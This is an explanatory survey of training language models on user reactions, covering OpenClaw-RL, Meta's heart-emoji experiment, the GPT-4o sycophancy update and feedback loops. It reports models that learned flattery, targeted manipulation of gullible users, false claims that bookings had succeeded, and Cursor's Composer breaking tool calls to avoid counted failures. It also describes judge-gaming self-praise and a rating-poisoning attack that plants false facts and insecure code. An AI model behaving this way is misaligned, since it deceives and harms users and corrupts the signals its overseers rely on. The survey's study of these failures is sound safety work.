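User information made very little difference on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no user histories. User-based rewards won 77.9% of comparisons after correction for length, and the same method without personas won 77.0%. The rewrites won 35.2% with feedback and 34.7% without it.

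Jin and colleagues also trained a model on 10,000 incorrect maths solutions. A simulated user pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it, and the model rewrote the solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the simulated user relied on human annotations of each step, so its feedback was far more reliable than most real users' would be.

Filtering mattered more than anything else they tested. They discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. User-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the held-out conversations with this filtering, but only 2.5 without it. The reward model's scores therefore determined which user reactions were used, and a developer without a good reward model might gain very little.

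Variety among users helped as well. Training on all 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount of data from just ten.

All of this used a fixed dataset of finished conversations, so no updated model affected what users wrote next. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from continuously training a deployed model on its own conversations, but they didn't test this.

### OpenClaw-RL

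*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that updates the model during use. The system trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and treats each new message or tool result as a reaction to the assistant's previous step. Separate programs answer the user, judge past replies and update the weights, so users don't have to wait for training to finish. In the experiments on personal assistants, other language models played the users.

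A judge model reads the reply and what came next, and votes +1, −1 or 0. If it votes several times, the majority decides.

- It gives +1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool runs successfully.
- It gives −1 if the user repeats the request, corrects the reply or asks for a change, or if the reply causes an error.
- It gives 0 if the reaction is ambiguous.

A version of GRPO uses these scores to update the model. In live use, each message gets only one reply, so there is no group average to subtract, and the score itself is the advantage for every token.

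The judge also decides whether the reaction contains information that would have improved the reply. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, "You should have checked the file first" might become an instruction to read the file before answering. The model that wrote the reply then rescores it, much as in the hindsight method, but with the hint in the prompt instead of the user's raw message.

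One loss combines the two signals:

loss = w₁ × loss from scores + w₂ × loss from hints

Both weights are 1 by default. Scores are available for most replies, but each applies to the whole reply. A hint can single out particular words, as in the hindsight method, but many reactions contain nothing to turn into a hint.

For the hint, the software looks at the four most likely tokens at each position in the reply. Each token v gets an advantage of

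A(v) = w(v) × clip( log π(v | hint) − log π(v), −C, C )

where w(v) is the token's share of the probability among those four, and clipping replaces any value beyond the limit C with C or −C. In these experiments C was 1. If a hint lowers a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.03, the difference of −2.3 counts as −1.

The judge writes three candidate hints, and the system picks the one that least changes the model's four most likely tokens. Wang and colleagues reason that a hint that shifts the model towards completely different words gives an unstable target.

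The test used three simulated users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly grading comments. None of them mentioned their preference in their first message. The model counted as having learned a preference once its first reply satisfied that preference in three sessions in a row. The table shows how many sessions this took, averaged over five trials, when all three users trained one shared model and when each trained a separate one.

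| Method | Joint training | Separate training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory system, no weight updates) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory system, no weight updates) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals was clearly faster than using either alone. With joint training, it was also faster than both memory systems, but this advantage disappeared with separate training. For the student, Mem0 took 13.4 sessions, compared with 19.2 for the combined signals. Speed alone would therefore give someone with a private model little reason to prefer weight updates, although memory systems take up space in the context window.

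Wang and colleagues think joint training helps because the three goals are related. It may also help by providing data faster, because the system updates the weights after every 16 samples, and three users together need fewer sessions each to produce them than one user does. The preferences were also easy to keep apart, since the first message showed whether the task was homework, grading or writing comments. Users who made the same request but wanted different answers would be a harder test.

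With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the combined method took 12.5 sessions when hints were chosen carefully and 16.1 when they were chosen at random, slightly worse than the 15.8 sessions with scores alone. Using only the token the model had written, instead of the four most likely ones, raised the smaller model's joint-training figure from 10.3 to 31.0. The hindsight method may have the same weakness, since its experiments relied on a similar one-token estimate.

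The training could also become unstable. In a separate experiment, where a model used tools to solve maths problems, the hints made its replies longer and longer. By the end, half of the replies were cut off at the length limit when the differences in log-probability were not clipped, and a fifth when they were. Choosing hints at random also destabilised that training. The trials with personal assistants lasted at most 72 sessions, so they can't show whether the same thing would happen after months of use.

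### Working out what caused the reaction

Suppose a user asks how to fix a printer, gets a reply and never writes again. The conversation looks the same whether the advice worked or the user gave up and asked a colleague.

Treating silence as approval works only if most replies are good. Suppose 80% of users who get a good reply and 40% of those who get a bad one leave without responding. If 70% of the replies on a subject are good, 82% of the silent users got a good reply. If only 30% are good, that falls to 46%. The rule therefore rewards more bad replies than good ones on the subjects where the assistant most needs to improve.

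Excluding silent users doesn't solve this, because the remaining reactions will overrepresent complaints. Jin and colleagues note that people often end a conversation once they are satisfied, so an assistant could please most of its users and still receive mainly negative scores.

A user who carries on is just as hard to interpret. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) left out cases where a user ignores an error and continues, because software can't recognise them without already knowing that the reply was wrong. The instructions for OpenClaw-RL's judge assign +1 when the user moves on, but 0 when the follow-up is unrelated and doesn't indicate success or failure, so the same message could reasonably get either score.

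Even a clear complaint may not be about the latest reply, since users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer. Liu and colleagues assumed that complaints were always about the latest reply, and list this as a limitation. In the pasta example, the user complained because of a requirement they hadn't mentioned. OpenClaw-RL instructs its judge to treat any request for a change as negative, so the judge would penalise a good recipe.

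Hao and colleagues built a system that stores a user's preferences as notes and learns which ones to put in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. After a strongly negative reaction, the system tries to separate a poor choice of notes from a poorly written reply by checking whether any of the notes it retrieved resembled the request. If none did, 90% of the score goes towards correcting the choice of notes. If one did, the share drops to 20%, because the fault probably lay in how the model wrote the reply.

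They chose these percentages by hand and tested the system on simulated users. But without this step, the numbers representing each user's preferences grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction.

Evidence from after the conversation can be more reliable than the user's reactions during it. Cursor can check whether an edit is still in the codebase later, which is a better sign of the edit's quality than whether the programmer thanked the agent. For most conversations, including the one about the printer, the developer has no record of what happened afterward.

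## How models learn to game user reactions

Users react to what they notice when they read a reply, but whether the reply helps them also depends on what happens later, such as whether the advice works. Training on reactions makes a model better at producing them, and some of the easiest ways to produce them leave users worse off.

### Why approval favours flattery

Suppose a developer rewards a model according to how many users approve of its replies. Flattery raises approval by 5 percentage points on every reply. Accuracy raises it by 10 points, but only on the one reply in ten where the user can check the answer. The average gains are

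flattery: 5 points

accuracy: 0.1 × 10 = 1 point

When the model has to choose between accuracy and flattery, training favours flattery, even though users value accuracy twice as much when they can recognise it. Training would reward the two equally only if users could check half of all replies.

Even a lead of 4 points, or 0.04 as a fraction, compounds over repeated updates. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, each round multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(0.04/0.04) = e, or about 2.7. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, a model that starts out flattering in 10% of its replies does so in 23% after one round, 69% after three and 94% after five.

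A model can score higher still if it can tell which answers the user is able to check. It earns 10 points for each accurate answer the user can check and 5 for each flattering answer the user can't, for an average of 5.5. This can happen without the model planning it, because the policy gradient makes a reply more likely if it earned more approval in its context, and the context includes whatever the user has revealed about themselves.

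### Heart reactions at Meta

Training a model on user approval can teach it sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, but it can also reward stranger habits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's assistant on the heart emoji, which users attach to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart. They then used its prediction as a reward for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

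They compared three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Both versions trained on hearts learned to end conversations, asking about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

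Before this training, hearts had looked like a good signal. Users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active a week or two later. Across ten earlier models, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave, but Meta had not trained those models directly for hearts. The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase after training, but training had weakened the link between getting a heart and having a useful conversation.

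The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals. These flaws matter because the positive signal came from one message in a thousand, yet the update changed the model's tone in general. The 28% gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

Han and colleagues write in their summary that the training maintained helpfulness and safety, which fits the middle version better than the most heavily trained one. The 16% loss is a reward model's estimate, so it doesn't directly measure how much worse off users were. The researchers suggest preventing the needless goodbyes by rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

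### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Ending a conversation early is a mild harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns when much worse behaviour earns approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies up or down. The researchers then updated the model with KTO, a method related to DPO that learns from ratings of single replies instead of comparisons between pairs, and used the new version in the next round. They ran this cycle in four settings.

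| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good short-term experience after going ahead | To leave out the risks |
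| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. A model can be expected to learn what its users reward, so an experiment where most users did not reward harm is more informative.

In this version of the therapy setting, the model saw background notes on each user. Some notes implied that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only those users approved of harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result held when the notes didn't mention gullibility, so the model could use other differences between the two groups.

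This behavior would be hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are manipulable, a developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none that involve a manipulable user. The model trained with 2% manipulable users also scored the same as the original model on three standard tests, two for sycophancy and one for toxicity. Even models trained entirely on manipulable users often showed no change.

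Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's message. A developer checking the reasoning for an admission of manipulation would therefore often find a sympathetic excuse instead.

The main weakness of these experiments is their simulated users. The researchers concede that the advice setting is unrealistic because its users reliably had good experiences after doing something harmful. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since a few real users who reward bad advice could be enough to teach a model to give it. They also cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

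Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. All of these models are old by 2026 standards, so the speed and severity of the effect may differ in a current assistant. But the ratings would still reward a more capable model for acting differently with different users.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training data into every round. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The added examples did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so those tests overstated how much safer it had become.

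They then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting.

In the booking setting, filtering backfired. The filter caught claims that a failed booking had gone through, so the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This harm was more difficult for the filter to detect.

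The filter was better at detecting harm in the therapy and political settings, but the model still learned to behave badly there. The filter removed the obvious cases but let borderline ones through, and training on those pushed the model towards the same bad behaviour. A threshold on individual conversations therefore didn't limit what the model learned from thousands of them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

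The best-documented failure of this kind in a product involved a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained and tested this version before releasing it to everyone, and its weights did not change while people were using it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The released model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

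The new model mostly did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and chat, and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because the users in the trial had liked it.

That trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. If people approve of flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. An independent check would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model still disagreed with users who were wrong.

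OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

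The fuller account promised several changes to the release process:

- OpenAI would add tests for sycophancy.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if the user trials looked good.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who had agreed to give feedback.
- Testers' judgments would count for more, and OpenAI would announce even small updates.

It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the failure. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results for each change separately. The case is good evidence that the side effects of a reward based on approval can go unnoticed in a normal release process, but weaker evidence of how strong those effects are.

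### Shortcuts in Cursor's training

OpenAI took about two days of monitoring to decide that its update had gone wrong. In that time, Cursor's schedule would allow nine new versions of Composer, its coding agent, each trained on users' reactions to an earlier one. Jackson and colleagues consider gaming a bigger risk in this kind of training than in simulations, because the model can exploit flaws anywhere in the system that turns usage into rewards. They describe two shortcuts that Composer learned.

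The first involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it.

Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets −1. On a task where the model succeeds 30% of the time, an honest attempt gets an average reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, while breaking the call gets 0 because the example is discarded. The model therefore does better by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor removed this advantage by counting broken calls as failures.

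Composer's second shortcut was to ask clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Asking is often right, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

The same reward calculation led to the improvement in Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, which also gets zero reward when it makes no suggestion. Avoiding a penalty can be good judgment or gaming, depending on what the developer wanted, which the reward may not fully capture.

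Frequent updates give a shortcut more chances to spread. If each update raised the odds of a shortcut by 10%, a model that initially used it 1% of the time would use it about 20% of the time after a week of updates every five hours. Frequent updates also let the developer correct the reward sooner, if someone is tracking a metric that reveals the shortcut. Composer's editing rate was easy to track because Cursor already knew it was important.

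Jackson and colleagues argue that live users also make it harder for a model to cheat undetected, because people trying to finish their work notice when a tool fails. They describe each attempt at gaming as a useful bug report. Users could plausibly notice broken tool calls and missing edits, but not hidden faults such as a security flaw in code that runs correctly.

These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The two cases are believable, partly because Cursor had little reason to invent faults in its training. But Cursor caught these cases and chose to publish them, so they can't show how many shortcuts went unnoticed.

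### Gaming the judge

When a language model judges what a user's reaction means, the model being trained can earn a higher score by misleading the judge, even if users respond exactly as before.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a similar failure with scores from a judge model instead of user reactions. The team trained a model to predict what a computer environment, such as a command line or a phone app, will display after an action. The judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism. The model began adding praise for its own work to the predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate.

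The Qwen Team used three remedies. First, a program checked some predictions against known requirements and gave a pass or fail that wording could not influence. The team combined the judge's reward with the program's at a ratio of nine to one. Second, the judge's instructions separated content with one correct form from content that could vary, so that praise in the first kind earned no reward. Third, software extracted the prediction from the output so that the judge did not see the model's reasoning.

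The team reports that training with the combined reward was stable, but not how much each remedy contributed. The first remedy would also be the hardest to apply to conversations. A program can compare a predicted file listing with the real one, but it has no correct answer to check against when judging whether a user who wrote "OK, thanks" was satisfied.

A judge of user reactions has to read the model's reply to understand what the user is reacting to, so the reply can influence its verdict. If a reply ends with "That should fix the problem completely", the judge might interpret an ambiguous user reaction more favourably. Hiding the reply would remove this influence, but the judge could no longer tell whether "No, the other one" was a complaint.

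The model can also earn a good score by changing what the user does. For example, OpenClaw-RL's judge gives +1 when a user moves on, so an assistant that talked someone out of a booking might earn the same score as one that completed it. The judge would have followed its instructions correctly, so a more capable judge would help only if the developer also gave it better instructions or access to the booking records.

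### Users who steer the model on purpose

Some users try to change a model's behaviour deliberately. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting offensive messages, which Microsoft's Peter Lee attributed to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability.

The public evidence that Tay learned from abusive users is thin, though people often cite it as a model that did. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim from Tay's website that the bot got smarter the more people chatted with it, but this marketing copy doesn't show whether conversations changed any weights. According to PCWorld, Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that Tay would repeat a phrase when asked and then add it to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase on request requires no learning,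 so the offensive posts alone don't prove that Tay learned from users.

The evidence that such attacks can work through ratings is much stronger. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could insert false claims into a model using only prompts and ratings. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, mainly Zephyr, on 2,000 rated replies, 10% of them from the simulated attacker.

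One false claim described an invented animal as real. In two-option questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before training and 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the attack. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have revealed the attack.

The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and does little to cancel their effect. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that wrong labels do more harm when they follow a rule. Pooling many users' feedback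 may therefore protect a model less than its developer expects.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model reverted to its earlier answers instead of repeating the false facts. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. A developer would probably notice if half of all ratings promoted the same claim.

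Insecure code was a more serious exception. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model used an unsafe setting in 60% of open-ended coding tasks. The researchers think it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to replace a fact it has learned. This fits the formula for reward training, which reweights replies the model could already produce.

Some of the evidence is less general than the researchers claim. They describe the effect under DPO as comparable to that under KTO, but for DPO they report only 11% in two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. They also couldn't test the safeguards of commercial systems, which might limit how many ratings one account contributes or discard repetitive ones. Such safeguards would directly reduce the number of poisoned ratings, though an attacker with many accounts could get around them.

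Giving each user a separate adapter would contain this kind of attack, but it could make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues expect a model trained for one person to exploit that person's weaknesses more precisely, since ratings from less vulnerable people would no longer influence the update.

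## When updates change the users who supply the signal

Suppose an assistant wrongly tells people that the library closes at eight. Some of them believe it and mention the closing time in later conversations. If the developer trains on those conversations with a next-token loss, the users' statements count as new evidence for "eight", although the users got that time from the model. The updated model then says "eight" more often and misleads more people.

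Updates create a feedback loop when they change the model's replies, the replies change what users say, believe or ask, and the next update uses the signal from those changed users. This can happen even when the training software interprets every reaction correctly. Gaming is different because it doesn't require users to change.

A model's replies also affect which users stay. For example, a model that gives short answers might start with equal numbers of users who like them and users who want detail. If short answers drive away 5% of the first group and 15% of the second each month, the first group will make up 79% of the remaining users after a year. The feedback will then favour short answers far more strongly than it did at the start, even though no user's preferences have changed.

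### A toy model of the loop

This model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let m be the model's slant on some question, with 0 as neutral, and let u be the average slant that users express. Users express a slant of b when the model is neutral, and they also take on a fraction c of the model's slant:

u = b + c × m

Each update moves the model part of the way towards its users, at a learning rate of η:

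new m = m + η × (u − m)

The model stops changing when m equals u, which happens at

m = b / (1 − c)

The table shows what happens to a model that starts out neutral, with b = 0.1 and η = 0.1.

| Influence on users (c) | Slant after 10 updates | After 100 updates | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | No limit |
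| 1.1 | 0.10 | 1.70 | No limit |

As long as c is below 1 and the steps are small, the learning rate affects only how fast the model reaches its final slant. Halving the rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed.

After ten updates, a loop that will settle at 1.0 looks almost the same as one that will never settle, so a developer could not tell them apart from a short trial. Comparing the model with its current users wouldn't help either, because the two match perfectly once the loop settles, whether the users have moved from 0.1 to 0.2 or to 1.0. To notice the change, the developer would need a record of what users were like beforehand, or a comparison group that never used the model.

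### Why a stable model need not be a good one

The general theory of such loops comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about, as when a traffic forecast affects which road drivers take. Let D(θ) be the data that people produce in response to a model with weights θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

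performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on D(θ)

Retraining doesn't minimise this directly. It finds the best weights for the current data, then collects new data with the new model and repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data collected with it gives the same weights.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if three conditions hold:

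- The gradient changes smoothly, by at most β times any change in the weights or the data.
- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- A change in the weights changes the data by at most ε times as much, and ε is less than γ/β.

Under these conditions, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than one. In the toy model with a squared loss, β equals γ and ε equals c, so the third condition becomes c < 1. If the conditions fail, retraining may never converge. In one example, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

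Large neural networks don't have a strongly convex loss. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by letting the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its weights. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, reports that repeated retraining can reach a stable point for such models. But this work concerns classifiers, which are much simpler than a model that holds conversations.

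The original theory and the toy model also assume that the same model always produces the same data. But users remember what they have read. If a developer restores last month's weights, users who have since changed their minds may not change them back, so the same weights may produce different data.

Even a stable model may not have the lowest possible loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias grows with the model's estimate of it. Suppose the coin would land on its favoured side 60% of the time without the model's influence, and that 30% of the model's estimated bias is added to the real one. Retraining settles on an estimate of 64%, which is correct for the resulting coin. But an estimate of 75% gives the lowest performative risk. The coin then lands on its favoured side 67.5% of the time, so the estimate is too high, but the coin's greater predictability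 reduces the loss by more than the error increases it.

The two solutions stay close together if the model has little influence on the data and the loss is well behaved. With more influence, retraining can reach a much worse solution. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where it converges to the point with the highest performative risk. Even a low performative risk only means that the model predicts people well, which it can also achieve by making them more predictable.

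### When changing users improves the score

Ordinary retraining takes the current data as given, so it doesn't directly reward a model for changing its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated when training starts to reward this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by making its users easier to predict.

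In one test, an agent chose between cooperating and defecting on every turn. Cooperating lowered the agent's reward by half a point immediately but raised it by a full point on the next turn. The training rewarded only the current turn, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains several copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. When there were many copies, they often learned to cooperate. Each copy still trained only on its current reward, but having cooperated earlier raised its score by the time the outer loop compared them. Another learning method, Q-learning, led to persistent cooperation in three of five runs without an outer loop, so the outer loop was not the only possible cause.

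Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and shifted the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change occurred only at accuracies above 60%, so a weak recommender might pass a test that a stronger one would fail.

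One remedy was to rotate the copies between separate environments, so that no copy benefited from changes it had caused. This mostly worked in the simple tests, but not in the recommender.

The simulated users changed because the researchers had programmed them to, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily real people change. It does show that how a developer selects models can matter as much as the reward. AI companies also compare versions on live users and keep the one with the best results. If the trial lasts long enough for users to change, a version could get the best results by changing them, even if its training never rewarded that.

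### Loops in recommender systems

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies how a user's interests change. In its simulation, clicking on an item could increase a user's interest in it, and ignoring the item could reduce that interest. The user's interest also affected the chance of a click. The paper calls this process degenerate if interest moves arbitrarily far from where it started, in either direction.

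They proved that this can happen under mild conditions when the system keeps showing the same item. It is enough that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level, and some chance of falling when it is below that level. One simple version of their equations is

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

With k above zero, this has the same form as the toy model with c above 1.

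The researchers then compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Users' interests narrowed fastest with a recommender that always knew which items would reinforce themselves most. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests came second, followed by two learning algorithms that sometimes tried other items. Random recommendations were slowest, but even with these, interests eventually became extreme. Better predictions therefore sped up the loop. Only the continual addition of new items reliably prevented it, by ensuring that no single item came back indefinitely.

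Users keep bringing up new subjects, which may have a similar protective effect. But the assistant's tone and general outlook appear in almost every reply, so they are more likely than its answers on any one subject to reinforce themselves.

The evidence from real recommenders is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite studies that found narrowing or polarisation and others that found the opposite. They also cite a Facebook study in which people's own choices mattered more than the algorithm.

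### Whether people adopt a model's words and views

A loop requires that the model influence its users, which corresponds to c in the toy model. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence, from an experiment with 1,506 participants. Participants wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey. The experiment therefore supports a causal claim, but only about a deliberately biased assistant and a single writing task.

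A model can also influence people without taking a side. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes a study in which AI suggestions led Indian authors to write about Indian festivals and foods in more generic or exoticised terms.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", suddenly became more common after its release. The analysis attributed the increase to ChatGPT using a synthetic control, which combines comparable data to estimate what would have happened otherwise. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but it depends on the quality of the comparison data.

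The conclusions of *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) are more cautious. The paper found a moderate increase in some of the words AI overuses in unscripted speech, much smaller than the sharp rise in written text. The difference suggests people often paste in model-written text without necessarily changing how they speak. The paper had no comparison showing what would have happened without language models, and some of the words may already have been growing more popular.

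Users' messages can also become more uniform over time. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) analysed chat logs and found that people increasingly repeated their own earlier patterns, especially in how they phrased requests. By one measure, the distance between a user's wording and their most similar earlier message fell to about 20% of its starting value after 20 sessions. Some of this drop could occur just because a longer history offers more chances of a close match. Early sessions were also strongly associated with later wording and with whether users stayed, but existing differences between users may explain this.

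These studies measure only the model's influence on people. A full loop also requires the changed users to affect the next version of the model.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to study both how a model learns from its users and how it then influences them. They propose that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to correct.

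In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes their own noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which learns from everyone's current beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again when it comes back to them. Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI. The group settles on a false belief if

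(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. In simulations, the group converged on the truth when the product was 0.9 and on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

The condition would be easy to meet with millions of users if λ₁, the weight the AI gives each person, stayed the same as the group grew. If that weight is instead 1/(N − 1), as in an average, the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI's reported beliefs more than equally confident beliefs of their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may fall as groups grow.

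They also had 100 agents, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, repeatedly consult an AI authority that summarised the agents' own opinions. The agents moved towards one extreme on all four topics. But no weights changed, and the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so this demonstrates how lock-in could happen.

For evidence from real users, one study analysed about 838,000 conversations in WildChat, covering a year in which the site switched between versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Software extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree and measured how widely they were spread across it. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics and religion.

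Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three version switches, though some other measures gave weaker or opposite results. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six analyses pointed to lower diversity after version switches, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

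A change on the day of a switch is better evidence of causation than a gradual trend, because most other influences don't change that suddenly. But new versions differ from old ones in many ways. If a version is better at coding or declines more political questions, people may ask about different things, even if it has learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues also couldn't observe which conversations OpenAI had used for training. The results therefore give some evidence that new versions change what users write, but little evidence of a complete loop. Qiu and colleagues call them early-stage evidence and recommend randomised trials.

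Such a trial could randomly assign people to a fixed model, a model updated on their own group's feedback, or one updated on another group's feedback. Comparing the last two would show what the feedback loop adds to ordinary updating.

### One shared model or one for each user

In the toy model, the outcome depends on whose feedback a model learns from. Suppose 80% of users start with b = 0.1 and 20% with b = −0.1, and c is 0.9. If every user has a separate model, the two groups end up at 1.0 and −1.0, because each user and their model reinforce the user's small initial slant. If all users share one model that learns from their average, its slant reaches 0.6. The majority then expresses 0.64 and the minority 0.44, so the minority now leans the same way as the majority.

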